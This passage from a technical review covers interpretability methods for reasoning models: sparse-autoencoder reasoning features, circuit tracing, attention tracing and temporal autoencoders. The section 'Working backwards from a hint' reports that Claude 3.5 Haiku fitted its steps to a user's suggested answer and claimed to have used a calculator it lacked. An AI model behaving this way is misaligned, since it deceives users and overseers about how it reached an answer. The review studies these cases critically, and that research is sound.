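To search for reasoning features, Galichin and colleagues first compared traces from DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten expressions that were far more common in the traces: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". The model's accuracy seems to depend on these words. The extended version of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) reports that banning them reduced accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 20.0%, while banning the same number of random words reduced it only to 48.6%.

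Their ReasonScore ranks features by how much they concentrate around these words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=m_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{\,0.7}-m_i^{\text{elsewhere}}$$

Here $m_i^{\text{near}}$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activation in a window from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it, and $m_i^{\text{elsewhere}}$ is its share in the rest of the text. The factor $H_i$ ranges from 0, for a feature that responds to only one of the words, to 1, for one that responds equally to all ten. A feature with 0.4% of the activation near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.003 if it responds to them equally, and −0.001 if it responds to only one.

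Galichin and colleagues read the strongest examples for the top 200 features and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction at twice its maximum strength. The table gives accuracy, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
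|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues take the steering gains as causal evidence that the features drive reasoning, but the gains are weaker than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. Nine of the ten features they tested in full had already performed best on MATH-500 among 46 candidates, which biases the MATH-500 results upwards. They report no steering with randomly chosen features. It is also unclear how they measured the baseline. The steering results are majority votes over four answers, but the extended version of the paper gives the same baseline figures for single answers in the word-banning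 test. If the baseline comes from single answers, voting could account for part of the gain.

The features seem to depend on training for reasoning. None of the 46 had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary text. Between 51% and 60% had a close match after Galichin and colleagues adapted that SAE to the reasoning model and to reasoning traces. But training for reasoning also teaches a model to write "wait" and "alternatively", so features for that style of writing would appear at the same stage.

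### Swapping features between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) combined SAEs with activation patching in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*. They gave two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, school mathematics problems both alone and after three examples with step-by-step solutions. They then copied the strengths of some features from the runs with examples into the runs without them and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

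The copied features made the correct answer more likely in the larger model, but had no reliable effect in the smaller one and often did harm. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts produce more effective internal features in models that are large enough.

In Chen and colleagues' control, swapping randomly chosen features in the larger model often worked better than swapping those that differed most between the two runs. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for particular reasoning features. Chen and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The swap may instead carry over something general, such as the format of the worked examples. They also trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, and the main text does not explain how features in one SAE correspond to features in the other.

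The patch was applied at layer 2, on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a prompt that demonstrates reasoning, not the model's own reasoning.

### The trouble with contrasts

Many other studies find reasoning features by contrast. They run an SAE on text with reasoning and text without it, and pick the features whose activation differs most. Ma and colleagues measure the difference with Cohen's $d$:

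$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_i^{\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's average activation on the two kinds of text, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation within them. A value of 0.8 is considered large by convention.

SAE features that separate two kinds of text may not identify reasoning, because the texts also differ in many other ways. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, and a selected group of its features separated the two sets cleanly. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and a simple classifier that only counted words and phrases separated new examples with an AUC of 0.75. The features seemed to track mainly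 whether the solution was complete. The study is small, and the SAE was trained for only 500 steps.

Suppressing features doesn't isolate reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the most active features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it was reasoning, its mathematical formatting got worse each time. Suppressing one of the features also made the model write longer, more repetitive text, with more remarks about its own thinking. Features that are active almost everywhere probably support many things at once, so damage to the output is weak evidence of what any one of them represents.

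### Three requirements for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues treat a contrast as a hypothesis and then try to refute it. For them, a genuine reasoning feature has to meet three criteria:

- it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text;
- it stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider";
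- it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect failure. Suppose that every activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the presence of "wait", which always has the same direction $v_1$. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, which spreads randomly over $k-1$ other directions:

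$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

Here $a$ and $b$ set the sizes of the two parts, and $g$ is the random part. If the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction and all features at right angles, the penalty reduces each feature's strength by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

Take $\lambda=0.4$, so that each strength falls by 0.2. A cue with strength 1 keeps 0.8. Now let the varying part be just as large overall, but divided equally over 100 directions, with a strength of 0.1 in each. Every one of them falls below the threshold and disappears. In the theorem the strengths are random, so a few survive, but their expected sum of squares is at most

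$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For the numbers above, $u=2$ and the limit is about 5% of the original. A similar result holds for Top-K SAEs because they allow too few active features to represent so many small contributions.

The theorem explains how an SAE could keep "wait" and lose the rest, but it assumes that the varying part has no direction in common from one piece of reasoning to the next. If models had a direction for backtracking that stayed the same however they worded it, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and by the same mathematics the SAE would preserve it. The question at issue is whether such directions exist. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments rather than as a description of how SAEs train.

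### Token injection

The experiments covered 22 configurations, most of them combinations of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In each, Ma and colleagues selected up to 100 features with the largest contrast in activation between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few into the web text, typically three per 64-token excerpt. If a feature tracked reasoning, the insertions shouldn't change its activation much.

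In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43–96%. In one of the main configurations, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the average feature activation was 417 on web text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on real reasoning.

These percentages include small effects. A feature counted as at least weakly "token-driven" if its average rose by a fifth of a standard deviation under the most effective of eight ways of inserting tokens. Only 23–66% of features in the main configurations showed a large effect, and in the two older Gemma-2 models only 1–8% did. The averages for Gemma-3-12B also obscure the fact that the median feature rose from 26 to 69, well short of the 144 it reached on real reasoning. The baseline was untouched text rather than text with random tokens inserted, so part of the increase may come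 from disrupting the text. Token injection is good evidence that many candidates respond to surface cues, but it doesn't show whether they respond only to those cues.

Ma and colleagues also used two collections of reasoning text, one mathematical and one covering many subjects. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these features represent reasoning in general.

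### Counterexamples from a language model

Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test features that did not respond to inserted tokens. Gemini examined the passages where a feature was most active and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote text that had the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning to remove the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature reached half of its maximum activation on the real reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, could stop after finding three false positives and three false negatives, and gave the final verdict.

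None of the 248 features from the main configurations was judged to be a genuine reasoning feature, and confidence in that judgment was high for 236 of them. None of the 117 features from three additional models passed either.

In the worked examples, one of these features responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in a list of steps, and was just as active on instructions for packing china. Another was active on a passage about a child who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, in which the writer announces each step in the first person. It also responded to someone describing how they had "effectively" and "thoroughly" stocked a break room. When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem impersonally but kept the same subtraction, the feature was no longer active.

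Some of these counterexamples are open to dispute. In one false positive, a writer works out how to review a novel, deciding what to identify first and what to consider next. Ma and colleagues count this as text without reasoning, but planning a review is arguably a kind of reasoning. The impersonal version of the sticker problem keeps the arithmetic but omits the process of deciding what to do. A feature correctly labeled "working out the next step" could therefore respond to the original version and not the impersonal one.

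### Steering in the opposite direction

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues:

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, which fits only the last row. GPQA questions have four options, so an accuracy of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. It looks more like the result of a model often failing to give a usable answer than of one reasoning slightly worse.

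The two studies used different models and chose their features differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Ma and colleagues also doubt that steering could settle the question either way. Amplifying a feature that only detects "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often. The model may then check its work because the word is in the text, and accuracy may rise even though the feature represents nothing about checking.

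### How far the negative result reaches

Ma and colleagues tested an SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, so the two studies overlap more than their conclusions suggest. But Ma and colleagues selected its features by contrast rather than by ReasonScore, and did not report results for the 46 chosen by hand. Gemini's confidence was also lower for this SAE, and on the mathematical texts it was high for only 14 of the 20 features examined. The objection applies especially to the 46, because ReasonScore selects features for being active near ten words, but those features have not been through the same test.

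The definition is strict because it requires a single feature to respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else. The study includes no feature known to meet that standard, so it's unclear whether any could. A feature that responds both to "wait" and to a change of plan would fail, although it might be useful for following a trace.

The excerpts were also only 64 tokens long. An excerpt of that length can show a model's text changing approach but omit the approach being abandoned, which may be hundreds of tokens earlier. Many of the features detected openings such as "Let's break down" and "The problem asks", and short excerpts may favour such features.

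The main limitation of these tests is that they examined one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out information that is spread over many features or that no single direction can capture. The success of random features in Chen and colleagues' experiment would fit the first possibility. The evidence is therefore much stronger against labels such as "the backtracking feature" than against the idea that activations contain information about backtracking.

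In a direct response a few months later, *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the problem is training SAEs on individual tokens, because an SAE that has to reconstruct the activation at every token uses much of its dictionary for wording and formatting. They averaged activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE to reconstruct the averages. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a stable concept that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for a token-level SAE.

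They also tested whether SAEs could detect backtracking after the words that usually signal it were removed. The chunk-level SAE found 66% of cases, while two token-level SAEs found less than 5%. These figures don't show how often an SAE raises a false alarm. The result supports Ma and colleagues' diagnosis of token-level features, but suggests that the failure isn't a property of SAEs in general. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar result. When used to predict properties of whole reasoning steps, such as correctness, token-level features did no better than simple statistical baselines for most properties.

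However, each list of features now covers a chunk of up to 512 tokens, so it can indicate that the chunk contains backtracking but not where.

### A list for every token

Suppose an SAE had perfect labels and listed "arithmetic", "fractions" and "doubt" at the token "Wait" in the cookie problem. The list would describe part of the activation at one layer and one position, and ablation could show which of the three features made "Wait" more likely. But this would not show what the doubt was about, which could be the figure of one and a half cookies, the decision to divide first, or the wording of the question. Chalmers's point about "kill" and "humans" also applies here, because a set of active concepts does not specify a proposition.

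Putting the lists in order shows how feature strengths change over time but, like a row of probe readings, doesn't establish what led to what. If "doubt" peaks just before "multiplication", the model may still have selected multiplication before it expressed any doubt. A standard SAE processes each activation separately, and its equations don't connect features at different tokens. Chen and colleagues give this as the basic reason their own experiment could not trace effects through the reasoning.

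The strength of a feature's activation does not show whether the feature affected what the model did next. A "doubt" feature might be equally active in a trace where the model expresses doubt, checks a step and carries on as before, and in one where it starts again. Telling these cases apart requires suppressing the feature at the token where it is active and letting the model regenerate the text that follows.

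## Can circuit tracing reconstruct the steps of a computation?

Circuit tracing adds what lists of SAE features lack, the links from one feature to another, for one output token at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It produces an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the chosen token. (Walker and Ewetz use the same name for CAGE's graph, but the nodes there are pieces of text.)

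### A model with readable parts

An SAE reconstructs activations, but the network's feed-forward layers (MLPs) still do the computing between them. Because those layers are nonlinear, it is hard to tell how much one feature contributed to a later one. A transcoder approximates the layer itself by learning to predict its output from its input, using a sparse dictionary like an SAE's.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the predicted feed-forward output $\hat y^\ell$ are

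$$a^\ell=\operatorname{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

A replacement model uses these predictions in place of the outputs of all the feed-forward layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had 10 million features and agreed with the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

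The replacement model gives a different output from the original half the time, so it can't explain the original's outputs without correction. Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. Wherever a predicted output differs from the real one, they add the difference back as an error term. They also copy the attention patterns and the normalisation layers' scaling factors from the original run and hold them fixed. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt, and it may compute them through different steps.

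### Drawing the graph

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold.

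In an example with invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature receives a total input of 4 on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Texas" feature with strength 2 and weight 1.2 supplies 2.4 of this input, or 60%. A "say a capital" feature supplies 0.9, "Dallas" supplies 0.3 directly, and an error term supplies the remaining 0.4. If "Texas" gets 70% of its input from "Dallas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Adding up the strengths of all paths takes the same matrix sum that CAGE uses for sentences.

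Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and merge features that play the same role into "supernodes". For example, in a graph about an acronym, they merged three features that respond to different uses of "digital" because only the initial D mattered.

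Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. For now, the simplified diagrams in published case studies partly reflect human judgement about which differences between features matter.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

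Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route and the shortcut operated together.

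A graph describes the corrected replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find "California" features. When they activated these in the original prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

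Swapping features is more precise than patching a whole activation, because it changes only the features for the intermediate state. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably those that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state.

Some computations run in parallel rather than in consecutive steps. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92 while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

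### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also studied the couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used to test their natural language autoencoder. The first line ends with "grab it", and Haiku's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme.

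*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* summarises Hanna and Ameisen (2026) as setting two conditions for planning: the model has to represent the word before writing it, and that representation has to affect what the model writes. The couplet meets both conditions. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". Steering at other tokens had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a chosen word's features made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

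The plan also shaped the words leading up to "rabbit". In a second graph, for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted phrases of comparison, which lead naturally to an animal. The graph for "rabbit" alone would not have shown this. The graphs also show "habit", an alternative that never appears in the finished poem.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words.

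### Working backwards from a hint

In the third case, Haiku has to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user says they worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku writes that the cosine is 0.8 and multiplies it by 5 to get 4.

The graph for "0.8" led back to the 4 in the user's hint and to the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Haiku had divided the suggested answer by 5 to find an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. By contrast, when the problem needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64.

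A reader can't detect the division from the response alone, but someone who reran the problem with different hints could have become suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues also did this, and Haiku's steps consistently arrived at whichever answer the user suggested, whereas in the square-root problem it kept its own answer. The graph adds an account of how the hint enters the calculation, but not of why the model used the hint. The researchers also chose this example because they already had a good idea of what they might find.

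In a version without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. That is weaker evidence, because the graph may have omitted a calculation that did happen.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases tracing captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

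Some of the computation is in the error terms, which represent what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. An error term feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. In a graph for a request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused the request.

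Errors matter more in longer chains. If 80% of every node's input comes from sources other than error terms, 64% of the influence can be traced back two steps and 51% three steps. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score, which is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms, and a replacement score, which is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, whose features write to a single layer, scored almost as well on completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement, probably because their paths are longer.

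Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths partly by merging steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other through several layers. In the cross-layer graph, the repeated "Copenhagen" features collapsed into the first layer and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. If the original model does rely on that reinforcement, the more readable graph misrepresents the order of its steps.

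Interventions can catch such mistakes, but they are only partly independent of the graph. The usual procedure holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

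The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words, because the method holds attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku writes "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

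The graphs also contain only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents a fact about someone, this may be because those features stayed off, but a standard graph would not include them. Similarly, if a reasoning model failed to notice a mistake, the graph would omit any error-detecting features that stayed off.

### A trace of 5,000 tokens

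Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so the graph for the last token of a 5,000-token reasoning trace would start with about 1.2 million features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoder graphs to study planning, traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory. The same limit would cover about 0.6% of the 1.2 million features.

Each token the model writes also needs its own graph. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced reader can usually understand a successful graph within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At two hours each, reading 5,000 graphs would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Reading one graph per sentence, for perhaps 250 sentences, would take 500 hours.

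If a quarter of those 250 graphs succeeded, about 62 sentences would have a satisfying explanation. If success at each step were independent of success at the others, a chain of three steps that build on one another would be fully explained only once in 64 times. Successes probably aren't independent, and the one-in-four rate comes from short, hand-picked prompts. It may not apply to sentences in a long trace, where many tokens are easy to predict and others depend on distant text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that traces of thousands of words will require better methods, perhaps with AI help in interpreting the results. AI help would reduce the hours of analysis but wouldn't recover the parts of the computation hidden in the error terms.

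Joining the graphs is also a problem. As with attribution scores, paths traced back from the final 6 in the cookie problem can end at the written 96, while the multiplication that produced it is in an earlier graph. Between the two graphs, a sampling step picked "96" from the model's probabilities, and neither graph shows what would have followed if it had picked something else.

### Adding attention

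The first of these gaps to get a direct response was attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that the score a head gives to a pair of positions, before softmax, is a product of the activations at the two positions. If SAE features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$ make up the activation at the position that receives information, and features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$ make up the one that supplies it, the score is approximately

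$$\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\;f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. The full sum also has bias and error terms. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to every edge in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a feature for names of aunts and uncles was important on the word "Sally". When the researchers suppressed its effect on attention in the relevant heads, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on 1945. Moving those features to another option changed the answer to A or C.

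Haiku seemed to check whether a banana is yellow without recalling the colour and comparing it with the one in the question. One group of attention heads responded when the object and colour matched, and another when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, though there was no clear evidence that the model had worked out the sum. If reasoning models check their work this way, a line in a trace that verifies an earlier result may not involve redoing the calculation.

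The extension has drawbacks. To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs at every layer, so influence through the feed-forward layers is no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Error terms also obscured how the "correct answer" features arose. A head's attention depends on competition between positions, so explaining why the head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to others, which still takes manual inspection.

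Others have tried to make attention easier to understand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads use fewer connections. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention behind an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in an ordinary GPT-2. But the extra training changes the model, so this method doesn't explain the original model's outputs.

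Transcoders have improved gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shares a fixed budget of active features across layers instead of giving each layer its own quota. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. The comparison used 100 prompts, which the paper describes as a substantial evaluation because each graph takes so much compute.

### One graph for each written step

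*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) applies circuit tracing to written reasoning with a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). CRV builds one graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote. It summarises each graph in numbers, such as the count of active features and the density of connections, rather than reading the graphs. A classifier trained on these numbers then predicts whether the step is correct. The table gives CRV's AUC, the AUC of the best competing method, and the share of correct steps CRV would wrongly flag in order to catch 95% of the errors.

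| Task | CRV | Best other method | Correct steps flagged by CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

Probes trained on the average activation in each step scored only 0.53 to 0.56, so the graphs contained information that those probes missed. The connections between nodes contributed less to the result than the strength and influence of features. Removing the measures of connection reduced the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those of feature strength and influence reduced it to 0.883. The signs of error also differed between tasks, and a classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best competing method.

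In one case, Zhao and colleagues went from detecting an error to correcting it. Given (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. The feature was evidently necessary for the mistake. But addition was the only other operation left, so suppressing multiplication in any way might have worked. The experiment also doesn't show why the feature became active too early.

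Zhao and colleagues consider CRV too computationally intensive for practical use. They avoided reasoning models because search and backtracking would obscure the individual steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected tokens and combining the results into a compact graph for each sentence.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines a reasoning model at a point where the most likely next token is "Wait". Its graphs include only what training for reasoning changed, and show how the new features interact through the original base model. Features that promote hesitation helped cause "Wait", and much of their input came directly from the words of the trace rather than through other new features. Earlier backtracking words also directly raised the probability of "Wait", which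 fits base models' tendency to repeat patterns from the text so far. A model may therefore write "Wait" partly because it has written similar words before. The graphs may omit what the hesitation was about, because by design they leave out the base model's own computation.

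## Can features be learned that follow a computation over many tokens?

Standard SAEs treat each token separately, but several groups have tried to build token order into the training. If a feature stayed active for as long as a model used one approach to a problem, it would show where the model started and stopped using it.

### What a standard SAE assumes about time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to the training objective. For a text of $T$ tokens, an SAE minimises

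$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2+\lambda R(z_t)\Big)$$

This is the usual SAE objective added up over the tokens, with $R$ as the sparsity penalty on the feature strengths $z_t$. Minimising a sum of penalties is the same as maximising a product of probabilities, because $e^{-(a+b)}=e^{-a}e^{-b}$. Read this way, the penalty is a prior, which describes the feature strengths to expect before seeing any activation:

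$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Because this prior is a product of separate factors, it makes feature activations independent across tokens. A "fractions" feature that is active at one token is no more likely to be active at the next. Every factor also has the same form, so the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 as at token 5,000.

Activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B don't match these expectations. Lubana and colleagues took activations from the same position in many texts and estimated how many directions they were spread over. If $s_i$ is the share of the total in direction $i$, the estimate is

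$$d=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The estimate is 4 for four equal shares and 1.9 for shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat when the researchers shuffled the activations within each text. They also rebuilt activations as weighted sums of earlier ones. With 500 tokens of context, these sums captured up to 80% of the variance.

The first result doesn't show that single activations hold more concepts later in a text. Even if every text had just one topic, activations from different texts would spread over more directions as the topics emerged. The 80% isn't a forecast either, because the calculation uses the current activation to choose the weights.

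Although an SAE treats each token independently, it still has access to context because each activation already contains information from earlier tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a standard SAE feature becomes active, later activations stay aligned with its direction. The alignment lasts longer in real documents than in sentences spliced together from different documents. Letting each feature's strength at the previous token contribute to the reconstruction reduced the remaining error by less than 1%.

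Limiting how many features an SAE can use at once can make the active features change abruptly even when the activations change gradually. Suppose that activations move gradually along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. Each feature covers a single direction, so the dictionary needs several, say at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. An activation at 14 degrees gets the first feature and one at 16 degrees gets the second, so two almost identical activations have no active feature in common. If the SAE could use two features at once, features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would cover the whole arc, and only their strengths would change.

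Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that an accurate SAE must switch features between nearby activations if its limit on active features is no higher than the number of independent ways those activations can vary locally. A new feature in a reasoning trace could therefore look like a change of approach even though the model's activations have barely changed.

### Separating the expected from the new

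Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that the context makes predictable and a part that is new:

$$x_t\approx D\big(z_t^{\text{pred}}+z_t^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Both parts share the dictionary $D$. An attention layer builds $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ from a weighted combination of the encoded earlier activations, and a standard SAE encodes what is left. The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, so the predictable part can use as many features as the context requires. In the cookie problem, the predictable part might hold the topic and the procedure, while the new part at "96" might hold the number.

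The method keeps part of the old assumption because it still treats the new parts as independent of one another. The current activation also helps determine the attention weights, so "predictable" again does not strictly mean predicted from earlier tokens alone.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from the Pile, a large collection of general text. It explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best standard SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 66% for the new part. Much of the predictable part may therefore be close to constant.

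They tested whether the predictable part reflects structure that unfolds over time:

- **Stories.** GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with sharp breaks between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event. Standard SAE codes were generally dissimilar even within an event, and grouped tokens mainly by which word they were.
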